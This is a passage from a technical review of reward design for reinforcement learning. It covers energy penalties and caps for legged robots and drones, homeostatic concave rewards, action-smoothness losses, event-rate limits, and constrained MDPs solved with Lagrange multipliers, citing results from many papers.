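Some designers set the minimum charge above zero. *Decentralized Graph-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Reward Machines* (2021) counts a delivery drone as out of battery when its charge drops below 7.5%. Each move uses 2%, so a drone at that threshold can still make three moves, wherever it is. *Scheduling Drone and Mobile Charger via Hybrid-Action Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) bases the penalty on distance instead. The drone visits a list of points and is penalized as soon as it can reach neither the next point nor anywhere to charge. The penalty is larger if the drone has completed less of the task by then.

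Early feedback of this kind also helps the agent learn, as a progress term would help the delivery robot. *3D UAV Trajectory Design for Fair and Energy-Efficient Communication* (2023) notes that a drone that starts by moving at random has almost no chance of earning an arrival reward before its battery runs out.

### What energy terms do to a walking body

An energy term affects how a body moves as well as how much power it uses. Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, trained a four-legged robot with a much shorter reward than the 23-term example. Apart from small penalties for drifting sideways and turning, it is

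r = 20v* − 20|v − v*| − 0.04P

where v* is the target speed in metres per second, v is the actual forward speed and P is the mechanical power of the motors in watts. The first term is a bonus for every step on which the robot has not fallen.

At speeds up to the target, the first two terms sum to 20v. A robot that stands still therefore scores about zero, and moving forward scores higher as long as it takes less than 500 joules per metre. During training, the robot first learned to stand still and only later to walk.

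The researchers trained a separate policy for each of three speeds and did not specify a gait. At 0.375 m/s the robot walked, moving one foot at a time. At 0.9 m/s it trotted on diagonal pairs of legs, and at 1.5 m/s it bounced, with all four feet off the ground for about half of each cycle. The same gaits appeared on the real robot. In simulation, the three policies used 31, 41 and 91 units (apparently joules) of energy per metre. A conventional controller with preset gaits used 87, 77 and 94.

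When Fu and colleagues removed the energy term, every policy made the robot tap its feet at high frequency, which could burn out real motors. With the term in place, motor torque, foot slip and abrupt commands decreased during training, although the reward had no terms for them. Some of the penalties in walking rewards with more terms may therefore duplicate the effect of a single energy term.

But the energy term was not enough by itself. On perfectly flat ground, all ten training runs produced tilted, unstable gaits, and natural gaits appeared only when the simulated terrain was slightly uneven. A single policy trained directly for all speeds learned to walk and trot but never to bounce, so it trotted at high speeds, where trotting wastes energy. The researchers attributed this to the difficulty of the training problem.

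They did not test larger energy weights, but their figures allow a rough estimate. The bounce uses about 91 joules per metre, so standing still would score higher than bouncing if the weight were above 20 ÷ 91, or 0.22, about five times the value they used. Standing still would score higher than the slow walk if the weight were above about 0.65.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ECO*, tested nine energy weights from 0.001 to 0.1, in a reward with twelve other terms, on a 70-centimetre humanoid robot called BRUCE. The low weights saved no energy, the high ones made the robot unstable and prone to falling, and no weight in between gave a satisfactory result. A single weight may have been enough for Fu and colleagues because their robot had four legs, which leaves more room for error than two.

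Huang and colleagues then took energy out of the reward and capped it at 60 joules per 24-second episode, an average of 2.5 watts. The training algorithm penalizes energy use more heavily while the robot's average use is above the cap and less heavily while it is below. A robot trained the usual way used about 100 joules, so they tried caps of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. The lowest cap at which the robot still learned to walk reliably in the usual training time was 60, though they report that a finer search can get down to about 50.

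On the real robot, at about 0.12 m/s, the capped policy averaged 1.7 watts, compared with 3.9 for the policy trained with an energy penalty and 9.1 for a conventional controller. The readings varied widely, and the researchers picked runs with similar speeds for the comparison. In simulation, the capped policy saved roughly a quarter to a half relative to the policy trained with the penalty, less than on the real robot. The capped robot walked with straighter knees, lighter steps and less bobbing.

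A cap in joules is easier to choose than a reward weight because an engineer can measure how much energy the robot uses now and set the cap lower. The right cap still depends on the task. Huang and colleagues point out that climbing stairs requires higher steps than walking on flat ground, and suggest relaxing the cap for stairs.

### The case for "enough"

A price, a cap and a reserve all assume that using less of a resource is never worse. Some quantities can be too high as well as too low, such as temperature, or food and water in an animal. Biologists call the regulation of such quantities homeostasis. Pihlakas (2025), in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, and in an essay, *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, argues that rewards should copy it. The argument runs as follows:

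1. A need has an optimum. Beyond a certain point, more food harms the very thing that food was supposed to serve.
2. A surplus in one need does not repay a deficit in another. Eating twice as much does not make up for having nothing to drink.
3. A linear sum contradicts both premises. It values every extra unit equally, however much the agent already has, and lets any quantity stand in for any other.
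4. A linear sum is therefore the wrong form for needs. The score for each need should peak at a target and fall away on both sides, more and more steeply.

The essay suggests penalizing squared deviations:

score = −Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − tᵢ)²

Here xᵢ is the level of one need, tᵢ is its target and wᵢ is its weight. If food and drink each have a target of 10 and a weight of 1, a linear sum is 20 for levels of 10 and 10, 20 for 16 and 4, and 14 for 7 and 7. The squared score is 0 for 10 and 10, −72 for 16 and 4, and −18 for 7 and 7, so a moderate shortage of both scores higher than plenty of one and very little of the other.

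For quantities without a natural maximum, such as money, Pihlakas recommends diminishing returns, where each extra unit is worth less than the last. Both curves are concave, meaning they bend downwards.

The score is still a sum of terms, but the designer applies a curve to each quantity before adding it. Robot designers often do this already. For example, the base-height term in the 23-term walking reward is a squared deviation from a target.

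The second premise is weaker for machines than for animals. A drone that is short of time can often fly faster by using more charge, so a surplus of one resource does make up for a shortage of the other. The argument holds best where one resource can't be exchanged for the other.

### Foraging with a concave reward

In *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022) tested a concave function called SFELLA. It turns a positive total x into ln(x + 1) and a negative one into 1 − e^(−x). A surplus of 2 then adds 1.1 points, while a deficit of 2 subtracts 6.4.

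In the simplest foraging task, an agent crosses a gap between a food tile and a drink tile. Each step on the food tile adds 0.1 food and removes 0.09 drink. Each step on the drink tile adds 0.02 drink and removes 0.018 food. The gap drains a little of both. To keep both levels from falling, the agent has to spend roughly five steps drinking for every step eating.

In a linear sum with equal weights, the food tile is worth 0.01 per step and the drink tile 0.002, so the best plan is to stay on the food tile while drink runs out. Changing the weights can make the drink tile better, but each tile still gives the same reward on every visit, so the best plan is always to stay on one. The linear agent settled on a single resource. The SFELLA agent spent 57% of its time drinking and 11% eating, close to the required ratio, and kept both totals positive. It could do this because it also observed a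 running total of its gains and losses.

Smith and colleagues then added a tile that gave gold. When the gold was valuable enough, the SFELLA agent collected nearly 100 points of it per 1,000 steps, while its food and drink fell by about 2 points. The researchers present this as a sensible compromise, but a body that needs food and drink would slowly starve. The logarithm's diminishing returns make a deficit weigh more heavily but don't rule it out, because the logarithm has no upper limit and enough gold can still outweigh the deficit.

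They also tested the function on tasks with side effects, such as leaving a door open or pushing a box into a corner. The table gives scores after training; higher is better. The threshold method satisfies a limit on side effects first and pursues the task second.

| Task | Linear sum | Linear sum, side-effect penalty × 100 | SFELLA | Threshold method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottles that break | 27.4 | 36.0 | 36.0 | 36.0 |
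| Bottles that don't break | 43.7 | 43.6 | 43.6 | 43.6 |
| Doors | 25.0 | 43.0 | 43.0 | 43.0 |
| Box pushing | −4.0 | 40.0 | 4.4 | 40.0 |

SFELLA beat the plain linear sum on three tasks and learned faster than the threshold method on three. But a linear sum with a larger penalty did as well as any other method, so the plain sum's problem was its weight, which a designer can change while keeping the sum linear. No weight would have worked in the foraging task, so that task is much better evidence for the argument. SFELLA is also sensitive to scale, and it failed at box pushing until the researchers multiplied the side-effect penalty by 10.

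An agent may fail to learn from a suitable reward. Pihlakas used three standard algorithms to train agents in small grid worlds, where the agents could observe their own food level and lost points for eating too little or too much. After about a million steps of training, the agents scored between −90 and −93 on new layouts. Random movement scored −91, and a short set of hand-written rules scored 8. When the task was only to eat as much as possible, the best of the three algorithms nearly matched the hand-written rules. The rules' score on the balanced task shows that it is achievable. However, a million steps is a modest amount of training, and other methods may do better.

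### Who sets the range, and how hard the agent tries

When designers use a range, they have to judge where to set the targets rather than the weights, and a bad target can do as much damage as a bad weight. Suppose a designer tells the delivery robot to keep its charge between 80% and 100%, but a round trip uses 30%. Even if the robot leaves fully charged, it ends each delivery 10 percentage points below the range. With a squared penalty and a weight of 0.2, this subtracts 20 points, which cancels the reward for arriving, so the robot stays on its charger. Pihlakas's essay acknowledges that an unreachable target would absorb all of an agent's effort, because it would always be the furthest from being met, and that some targets have to be abandoned.

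Balancing needs too closely also wastes time. An agent that always attends to whichever need is least met spends much of its time switching between them. In the foraging task, the SFELLA agent spent about a third of its steps in the gap, where it collected nothing.

Pihlakas also raises the possibility that an agent uses unlimited resources to make sure it is within its range, and proposes diminishing returns for safety checks as well. Diminishing returns may not be enough. Suppose a robot fills a tank to a target level using an unreliable gauge, and relying on one reading leaves an expected squared-error penalty of 100 points. If the errors are independent, averaging 10 readings cuts this to 10 points and averaging 100 cuts it to 1. Each extra reading helps less but still helps, so a robot that loses no points for the time it takes should never stop measuring. Deducting 1 point per reading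 makes 10 the best number of readings, and deducting 0.01 points makes it 100.

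## Limits on how fast and how often an agent acts

A robot that takes 100 gauge readings to fill one tank may stay within its energy budget and still act too often. Designers limit the pace of behaviour in two ways. A rate-of-change limit caps how fast a command can change, for example at a tenth of a motor's range per step. An event-rate limit caps how many alerts, contacts or switches can occur in a period. Behaviour can satisfy one limit and break the other. A valve that snaps open once a day might break only the rate-of-change limit, while a drone that drifts onto a new course every few seconds might break only the event-rate limit.

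### Why the best command is often an extreme one

Suppose a stationary cart must reach a mark 8 metres away and stop there as soon as possible, and it can accelerate or brake at up to 2 m/s². The fastest plan is to accelerate fully for 4 metres and then brake fully, which takes 4 seconds. Engineers call this switching between extremes bang-bang control. Accelerating and braking at half strength takes 5.7 seconds.

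Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, explain why extreme commands can be optimal in other tasks too. They consider a body that responds in proportion to a command a, which can take any value from −1 to 1. At each instant, the best command maximises

σa − c(a)

where σ is how much a small push in the positive direction would improve the rest of the episode, and c(a) is any penalty on the command itself. Without a penalty, the best command is 1 whenever σ is positive and −1 whenever it is negative, however small σ is. With a penalty of |a|, the best command is 0 while σ lies between −1 and 1, and an extreme otherwise. With a penalty of a², it is σ/2, up to the limits, so a small need produces a small command.

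Seyde and colleagues then trained policies that could choose only the two extremes. On standard simulated tasks such as walking and running, these generally did about as well as ordinary policies, which often settled on the extremes anyway. This works in simulation because the simulated bodies' inertia smooths out the jumps.

*Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, 2020) describes drone controllers from an earlier project, Neuroflight, whose commands oscillated so fast that a real drone's motors could overheat or the drone could become impossible to fly.

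Training can also cause jerky commands. Mysore and colleagues built a toy task in which the agent observes its distance from a goal and can move by any amount. The ideal action equals the distance, but trained agents learned something closer to an all-or-nothing response and oscillated around the goal. In *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty*, Xie, Karol and Hodgins (2026) attribute jerky commands to the random noise that training adds for exploration. Some of the resulting jitter scores well, so the policy learns to reproduce it.

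Penalizing large commands can hinder learning. When Seyde and colleagues made rewards rare and added a penalty on command size, the ordinary policies learned to reduce the penalty by moving less and received no reward, like the delivery robot that stands still. The policies restricted to extreme commands solved the same tasks because they couldn't reduce the penalty this way.

### How the control frequency changes the penalty

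The usual smoothness term is the squared difference between successive commands,

k(aₜ − aₜ₋₁)²

where aₜ is the command at step t and k is the weight. The action-rate term in the 23-term walking reward has this form. A second-difference term, k(aₜ₊₁ − 2aₜ + aₜ₋₁)², ignores a steady change and penalizes changes of pace. Other terms penalize physical quantities, such as motor torque or jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes.

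The squared difference depends on the control frequency, which is the number of commands per second. Suppose a command rises from 0 to 1 in n equal steps. Each step costs k/n², so the whole ramp costs k/n. If the designer doubles the frequency, the same motion takes 2n steps and costs half as much. A jump from 0 to 1 in a single step costs k at any frequency. For a ramp that takes 0.2 seconds, the totals are:

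| Term | Ramp at 50 commands a second | Ramp at 100 commands a second | Jump at either frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared difference | 0.1k | 0.05k | k |
| Absolute difference | k | k | k |
| Squared second difference | 0.02k | 0.005k | 2k |

The absolute difference adds up the distance the command travels, so it penalizes a ramp and a jump of the same size equally. It discourages only unnecessary travel, such as going back and forth.

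Doubling the frequency without changing k therefore lowers the penalty for smooth motion relative to the rest of the reward. Doubling k as well restores the ramp's old penalty but doubles the jump's. If every weight is also multiplied by the step length, as in the walking reward, doubling the frequency alone cuts the ramp's penalty to a quarter and the jump's to a half.

The frequency also affects behaviour directly. Mysore and colleagues found that neural networks seemed more prone to jerky control when they could issue commands much faster than the body could respond. But a slower controller corrects its errors later. In *What Matters in Learning A Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real RL Policy…*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024) flew a palm-sized drone around a figure of eight. Its average distance from the path roughly doubled when they reduced the frequency from 100 to 50 commands a second.

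### Filters, hard limits and smoothness losses

A designer can also smooth commands outside the reward. A low-pass filter blends each new command with earlier ones, and a hard limit cuts off whatever exceeds a threshold. Chen and colleagues compared both with several reward terms on the real drone, tuning the weight of each term separately. The table gives the average distance from the path in centimetres:

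| Method | Slow | Normal | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on change in command | 1.6 | 2.8 | 5.1 |
| Penalty on size of command | 4.4 | 6.6 | 11.0 |
| Penalty on jerk | 2.4 | 4.7 | Failed |
| Penalty on acceleration | 18.3 | 32.9 | Failed |
| Hard limit on commands | 3.5 | 7.7 | 31.0 |
| Low-pass filter | Failed | Failed | Failed |

The penalty on change worked best at every speed, but only with a suitable weight. With half the chosen weight, some of the fast flights failed, and larger weights made the drone less agile and its tracking worse.

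The filter probably failed because it changes how the body responds to commands. If a filter adds a fifth of each new command to four fifths of its previous output, a sudden change in command takes 11 steps to reach 90% of its full effect. A policy trained without that delay may react to the weak initial response by issuing larger commands. In Mysore and colleagues' toy task, some filters made a well-trained controller overshoot, and one made it lose control completely. Training with the filter in place worked on simple tasks if the policy could also observe past states, but it failed on their drone.

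A limiter in the motor driver can cap how much the command changes per step, whatever the policy outputs, which neither a reward term nor a loss can guarantee. (The hard limit in the table caps the size of a command, not its rate of change.) For the same reasons as with filters, the limiter should be present during training, and the policy should observe the command the motor received.

The remaining alternative is a smoothness loss, a formula applied directly to the policy network's outputs, so the training algorithm can calculate which adjustments to the network would make those outputs smoother. A reward term, by contrast, affects the policy only by scoring behaviour the policy has tried.

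*Athena-WBC* (2026) tested this choice on a large humanoid robot that copies recorded human movements. It reports 91.8% success on a set of difficult movements when the reward included penalties on effort and abrupt commands. Removing these penalties raised success to 95.3%, but the average squared change in command nearly tripled, from 0.54 to 1.46, which is too jerky for a real robot. Adding a second-difference loss brought that figure back down to 0.56 with 93.4% success, preserving nearly half the gain. However, the original reward also penalized torque and joint speed, so some of the gain may come from dropping those penalties.

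### From CAPS to the methods of 2026

Mysore and colleagues' method, Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness (CAPS), made smoothness losses popular. Its temporal loss penalizes differences between the actions for consecutive states. Its spatial loss penalizes differences between the actions for a state and for a slightly altered copy of it, so that sensor noise has less effect.

On a real drone, the best Neuroflight controller drew 22.87 amps on average, while controllers trained with CAPS drew 4.86, almost 80% less. The CAPS controllers tracked less accurately, with an average error of 9.28 degrees per second compared with 5.19. A conventional controller did well on both measures, at 8.07 amps and 5.01 degrees per second. CAPS also used a simpler reward than Neuroflight, so the saving isn't due to its temporal and spatial losses alone. With only the temporal loss, the drone drew 7.59 amps,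 and with only the spatial loss, it tracked much less accurately.

CAPS can smooth too much. In *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Cao and colleagues, 2024), agents trained with CAPS followed a square wave and a cosine wave less accurately than agents trained with no smoothing. The paper's alternative, Grad-CAPS, penalizes the second difference (the difference between successive changes in action) divided by the net change. Changes of +15 and −10 score 25/5, or 5, as do smaller changes of +3 and −2, while steady changes of +15 and +10 score only 5/25, or 0.2. Grad-CAPS matched the unsmoothed agent on the square wave and beat it on the cosine wave. Many more such losses have appeared since, and *DAMPER* (2026) compares its own method with five others, all on simulated tasks.

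In February 2026, Xie and colleagues proposed penalizing the action Jacobian, a table of how much each command changes when each measurement of the body changes slightly. The penalty is the sum of the squared entries. Calculating it for an ordinary network made each round of training about 1.5 times slower, so they designed a network that takes only the motion to be copied as input and outputs a matrix K and an offset. The command is K times the body's state, plus the offset and the target joint angles. K is therefore the Jacobian, and the penalty needs almost no extra calculation.

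They trained simulated humanoids on three motions and measured how much of the command signal's energy lay above 10 cycles a second, roughly the limit of human control. Lower percentages are smoother:

| Method | Walking | Backflip | Table tennis footwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 8.8% | 26.6% | 27.1% |
| Reward penalty on change, weight 0.01 | 9.2% | 11.8% | 13.6% |
| Reward penalty on change, weight 0.1 | 5.5% | 2.8% | 2.0% |
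| Reward penalty on change, weight 1 | 1.5% | Not learned | 0.5% |
| Jacobian penalty, ordinary network | 2.1% | 4.0% | 5.6% |
| Jacobian penalty, new network | 0.9% | 8.7% | 1.3% |

A well-chosen reward weight gave smoother commands than the new network on two of the three motions. But the best reward weight for walking and footwork prevented the backflip, while a single setting of the Jacobian penalty worked for all three. The method also ran on a real four-legged robot, which hopped while swinging an arm. Xie and colleagues suggest that the penalty helped less with the backflip because it doesn't cover changes that depend only on time.

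Ahn, Lee and colleagues (October 2026), in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used the temporal loss without the spatial one. They point out that if two states can both lead to the same next state, the temporal loss pulls both of their actions towards the next state's action, and so towards each other. They prove that the average squared difference between two such actions is at most twice the temporal loss. This suggests that the loss could help with sensor noise, which researchers had assumed it did nothing about. The proof doesn't cover nearby states that lead to different next states, so the benefit under noise had to be tested.

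Their method, CATS, increases the weight of the loss steadily from zero during training. Across five simulated tasks and two learning algorithms, it cut a standard measure of high-frequency movement by 63.2% on average compared with no smoothing. It also stayed smoother when they added sensor noise in two of the tasks. The gradual increase mattered most when one of the algorithms trained a four-legged body called Ant. CATS scored 4,251 there, compared with 2,572 when they used the final weight from the start and 3,656 with no smoothing.

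Ahn and colleagues tuned CATS but took the settings for CAPS and three other methods from earlier work, which may have given CATS an advantage. A fairer test compared the temporal and spatial losses of CAPS at equal smoothness. The two losses scored similarly under moderate smoothing, but the temporal loss preserved much more of the score under strong smoothing.

The task was to hold a robot arm's hand within 10 centimetres of a target for one second. All the methods succeeded every time in simulation. On the real arm, the unsmoothed policy succeeded on 8% of 36 targets, CAPS on 50% and CATS on 72%. When the arm had to place a cube, the three methods succeeded 4, 6 and 5 times out of 10, respectively, but 10 trials are too few to tell them apart.

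In their 2026 papers, Xie and colleagues penalize every kind of sensitivity to the body's state, while Ahn and colleagues argue that such broad restrictions reduce performance. Neither group tests the other's method. The two groups may disagree because a policy that copies a recorded motion gets most of its changes in command from the recording, so it doesn't need to react as much to its own state.

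### What smoothness terms leave open

A smoothness term may slow a robot's recovery from a push. Suppose recovery requires the command to change by 1. The squared-difference penalty is k if the change happens in one step and k/5 if it is spread evenly over five. At 50 commands a second, the slower response finishes 80 milliseconds later, but it scores higher unless the delay loses more than 0.8k elsewhere in the reward. This is an inference from the formula, since none of these studies measured recovery time at different smoothness weights. The failed backflip does show that a heavy penalty can rule out fast movements.

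Smoothness penalties can also fail to remove slow oscillation. *Athena-WBC* reports that some movements kept a slow sway after the smoothness penalties were moved from the reward to a loss, and that raising the weight of the loss did not remove it. At 50 commands a second, a penalty on the squared difference between successive commands is about 350 times larger for a tremor of 10 cycles a second than for an equally wide sway that takes two seconds per cycle. If the penalty uses the second difference instead, the ratio is about 120,000. A weight large enough to stop the sway would therefore suppress almost every quick movement first.

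Penalizing only changes above a threshold leaves smaller oscillations unpenalized. If changes of up to 0.1 per step incur no penalty, a command can alternate up and down by 0.09 at every step. At 50 steps a second, it travels 4.5 times the distance from 0 to 1 every second without penalty. A hard limit of 0.1 per step would allow the same oscillation. Adding a small penalty on the absolute difference between consecutive commands would discourage it.

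### Limits on the number of events

A policy can also choose how often to act. In *TARC*, Sukhija, Treven and colleagues (2025) trained policies to output a command and the number of steps to hold it. To limit new decisions, they tried both a fixed penalty for each one and a budget.

The effect of the fixed penalty was hard to predict. On a four-legged robot, a penalty of 0.001 or less had no useful effect. Between 0.001 and 0.005, the robot made far fewer decisions with no loss of performance, but at 0.05 or more, performance collapsed. On a model car, the number of decisions hardly depended on the penalty.

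The designer sets the budget as the share of steps on which the policy may make a decision, and the training algorithm enforces it in the same way as Huang and colleagues' energy cap. The actual share deviated from the target by less than 5% on average for targets between 30% and 70%. Performance fell at targets of 30% and 40% but not at 60% or above.

With a fixed penalty of 0.005, the real four-legged robot made about 365 decisions per 1,000 steps and performed slightly better than a policy that decided on every step. The model car's throttle command changed 21% less in total, which should reduce wear. When someone pushed the four-legged robot as it stood still, it went from about 17 decisions a second to 50 and then slowed again. But it can't respond to a push until the current hold ends, which can take up to 60 milliseconds at 17 decisions a second. The longest hold that Sukhija and colleagues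 tested on this robot was 200 milliseconds.

These budgets apply to an average, so they permit bursts. Where bursts are the problem, as with alerts, the designer needs to limit the count within a window, but a count that restarts at fixed times can still permit them. Suppose the delivery robot may beep at pedestrians at most five times in each clock minute. It can beep five times in the last two seconds of one minute and five times in the first two seconds of the next, making ten beeps in four seconds without exceeding the limit. None of these studies tests such a rule.

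A sliding window closes the loophole by counting, at every moment, the beeps in the previous 60 seconds. The robot then has to observe when its recent beeps occurred. It can still use all five beeps at once and have none left for a child who steps out ten seconds later. A minimum gap of 12 seconds between beeps would spread them out, but it would also silence a second warning when two people step out in quick succession. A penalty for each beep, like the alert penalty in ACAS X, would allow that second warning but would not set a maximum number of beeps.

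## Penalties compared with explicit constraints

A designer who penalizes each beep sets the weight of the penalty and finds out only after training how often the robot beeps. If the designer sets a maximum number of beeps instead, the training algorithm works out how strongly to discourage beeping. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* gives the example of a car that is penalized for each collision. The designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm adjusts the penalty during training until the car meets it.

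### How a multiplier sets the price

A Markov decision process is the standard description of a reinforcement learning task. It lists the states, the actions, the chances of moving from one state to another and the reward. A constrained Markov decision process adds one or more costs, each with a limit. A cost gives each step a number, as a reward does, but the agent has to keep its total down. The problem is then to

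maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where π is the policy, J_R is its average return, J_C is its average total cost per episode and d is the limit. For the delivery robot, the return would be 20A − 0.1T, the cost would be 1 for each collision, and d might be 0.005, or one collision in 200 trips. The reward no longer mentions collisions.

The best-known way to solve such a problem is to combine the two quantities in a formula called the Lagrangian:

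L = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

The number λ, which is never negative, is the Lagrange multiplier. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Hold λ fixed and improve the policy's score on L. The term λd is the same for every policy, so this is ordinary training with a collision penalty of λ.
2. Measure J_C over recent episodes, then change λ by η(J_C − d), where η is a step size. If the result is negative, set λ to zero.

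The multiplier therefore rises while the robot exceeds the limit and falls while the robot stays below it. The table shows this for the two routes across the courtyard, with η set to 1,000. For simplicity, the policy switches to the better route at once.

| Round | λ | Better route | Collisions per trip | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Direct | 2% | +15 |
| 2 | 15 | Direct | 2% | +15 |
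| 3 | 30 | Direct | 2% | +15 |
| 4 | 45 | Detour | 0.1% | −4 |
| 5 to 7 | 41, 37, 33 | Detour | 0.1% | −4 each round |
| 8 | 29 | Direct | 2% | +15 |

From then on, λ moves up and down around 32, the penalty at which the two routes score equally. In the long run, the robot takes the direct route in 21% of rounds, which brings its average to exactly 0.5%. If the designer then doubled the time penalty, the break-even point would rise to 63. With a fixed collision penalty of 45, the robot would go back through the crowd, whereas λ would automatically rise to about 63.

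The swings remain even though a real policy changes gradually. OmniSafe's *Case Study*, part of the documentation for a library of these algorithms, reports large fluctuations in constraint violations during training, especially for PPO-Lagrangian. PPO-Lagrangian adds a multiplier to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used learning algorithm.

The multiplier usually adjusts the collision penalty only during training. Once the designer freezes the policy and installs it on a robot, the penalty no longer increases if the courtyard becomes busier.

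### A policy that no weight selects

Suppose that training can produce three policies, and that each has the same return and cost on every run:

| Policy | Task return | Cost | Score with weight w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 10 | 10 | 10 − 10w |
| Middle | 6 | 5 | 6 − 5w |
| Careful | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The middle policy scores higher than the careful one only if w is below 0.4, and higher than the bold one only if w is above 0.8. No weight satisfies both conditions, so the middle policy never has the highest weighted sum.

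On a graph of return against cost, a straight line from the careful policy to the bold one passes through a return of 7 at a cost of 5. The middle policy earns only 6 at that cost, so it lies below the line, and no weighting of return and cost gives a point below the line the highest score. If the middle policy earned 8, any weight between 0.4 and 0.8 would select it.

Now suppose the designer limits the average cost to 5. The best solution is to alternate between the bold and careful policies, for an average return of 7 and an average cost of 5. But half of the runs then have a cost of 10. If the designer meant the limit to apply to every run, the middle policy is the best of the three, with a return of 6.

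The multiplier method doesn't find the middle policy either. λ settles around 0.6, where the bold and careful policies both score 4 and the middle one scores 3. Training swings between the bold and careful policies, so a designer who saves the last policy gets one of those two.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which no weighted sum of rewards leads to the best constrained policy. Its remedy is to let the policy observe the multiplier, which keeps being updated while the agent operates. In the three-policy example, the robot would act boldly until λ passed 0.6, then carefully until λ fell back. This meets the limit on average over time, but the constrained quantity is still 10 in the bold runs.

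A penalty can select the middle policy if it is nonlinear, as the squared penalties for food and drink are. If the penalty is 0.06 times the square of each run's total cost, the bold and careful policies each score 4 and the middle one scores 4.5.

### Limits on the average and limits on every run

The word "constraint" can refer to any of several promises, and they allow different behaviour:

| Type of limit | What must stay within the limit |
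|---|---|
| Average | The mean total cost over many runs |
| Every run | The total cost of each run |
| Anytime | The running total at every moment of each run |
| Probability per step | The share of steps on which something unwanted happens |

The every-run and anytime limits differ only if the limited quantity can decrease during a run. A drone that uses more energy than allowed and then recharges can finish within an every-run limit, but it has broken an anytime limit.

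The main method for enforcing a limit on every run adds the remaining budget to what the agent observes, as the section on budgets described. This method can do better than any of the three policies above. Suppose a run has ten steps and a budget of 5 units. The bold policy earns 1 point and uses 1 unit per step, while the careful policy earns 0.4 points per step and uses none. If the robot can switch between them, it can act boldly until the budget is gone and carefully after that, earning 7 points and using exactly 5 units in every run.

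Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that an every-run limit can be too restrictive. The delivery robot's detour carries a 0.1% risk, so a rule against any collision on any run would keep it from moving. Their method also doesn't prevent violations during training. A follow-up, *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022), varies the starting budget during training, using either a simple feedback controller or a second learning algorithm. It reports that this can reduce such violations.

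*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) extends state augmentation to tasks that have no end. It also describes 2024 work in which McMahan and Zhu added the running cost to the state to handle anytime limits and proved how hard such problems are to solve.

A policy that takes its accumulated reward or cost as an input still needs that total after training. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) makes this point about rewards, and it applies equally to costs. A robot can get the energy it has used from a battery gauge, but it may have no sensor for the contact forces that a simulator can report. The paper suggests that a learned model could supply the missing values, but how well the policy kept to its limit would then depend on the accuracy of the model's estimates.

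### How much tuning constraints save

In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) ran the most extensive test of whether constraints make a designer's work easier. They trained walking policies for seven simulated robots, six four-legged and one two-legged, weighing 11 to 135 kilograms. The reward had only three terms, for following velocity commands, low motor torque and smooth commands. They expressed the other requirements as eleven constraints. Six limited how often something happened, such as a joint leaving its permitted range or the body touching the ground, and five limited averages, such as how fast the feet slipped.

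A logarithmic barrier can replace a Lagrange multiplier. For each constraint, it adds log(d − J_C)/t to the score, where J_C is the cost, d is its limit, and t sets how sharp the barrier is. The term hardly changes while the cost is far below the limit, but it falls ever more steeply as the cost approaches the limit.

The researchers changed only the torque reward weight from robot to robot, and it varied thirtyfold even after they adjusted it for the robots' masses. They also adapted some of the constraint limits, for example by requiring smaller robots to lift their feet less. All seven policies met their constraints in simulation. Policies for Raibo, the main test robot, still met them when the researchers doubled the weight on torque or smoothness. In about 25 minutes of recorded outdoor walking, Raibo's joint angles, speeds and torques were out of range 0.7%, 0.1% and 0.2% of the time,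 compared with a limit of 2.5%.

Kim and colleagues also worked through a small tuning exercise. A simulated robot could already walk, but it bumped its body, let its feet slip and didn't trot. With penalties, fixing these problems took nine rounds of training:

- The weight on body contact had to go from 1 to 100 to 10,000 before contact nearly stopped.
- The weight on slipping went from 1 to 100 to 10,000, which spoiled the walking, and then back to 1,000.
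- The weight on gait took two attempts, and the second one increased slipping again.

With constraints, the method's developers fixed one problem in each of three tuning rounds. The final policy also slipped less, at 0.09 metres per second compared with 0.12, and had a slightly higher velocity reward. This is a single tuning history, and it comes from the developers themselves. They changed the weights by factors of 10 or 100, so a more careful search might have needed fewer rounds.

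A stronger result is that the constraints transferred better between robots. Kim and colleagues tuned a reward with twelve terms for Raibo and then used it on ANYmal C, a robot twice as heavy. ANYmal C followed commands poorly and moved its joints far from their normal positions. Training with constraints transferred well, because "no more than 2.5% of the time" means the same on both robots, while the size of a penalty term depends on the body. Raibo did follow commands better with the twelve-term reward; its average error was 0.36, compared with 0.50 under constraints. That difference nearly disappeared when the researchers changed the formula for the velocity reward and retuned its weights.

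Constrained algorithms also have settings to tune. In *Evaluation of Constrained Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Legged Locomotion*, Lee, Schroth and colleagues (2023) tested several on a simulated ANYmal C with a joint speed limit of 6 radians per second. One of them, P3O, applies a penalty equal to a fixed weight times the amount by which the cost exceeds the limit. With a weight of 1, the robot broke the speed limit 62 times per episode, and the researchers had to raise the weight to 120 to get fewer than one violation per episode. When they rescaled the costs and rewards to comparable sizes, a weight of 1 worked on the first attempt.

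PPO-Lagrangian took more work to tune. Its first two settings produced almost no violations, but their reward was only about 1.7, compared with 24 for a good policy. Both used a cost limit of zero. The Lagrange multiplier falls only when the cost is below the limit, and the cost can't be negative, so the multiplier could rise but never come down.

### How well the limits hold

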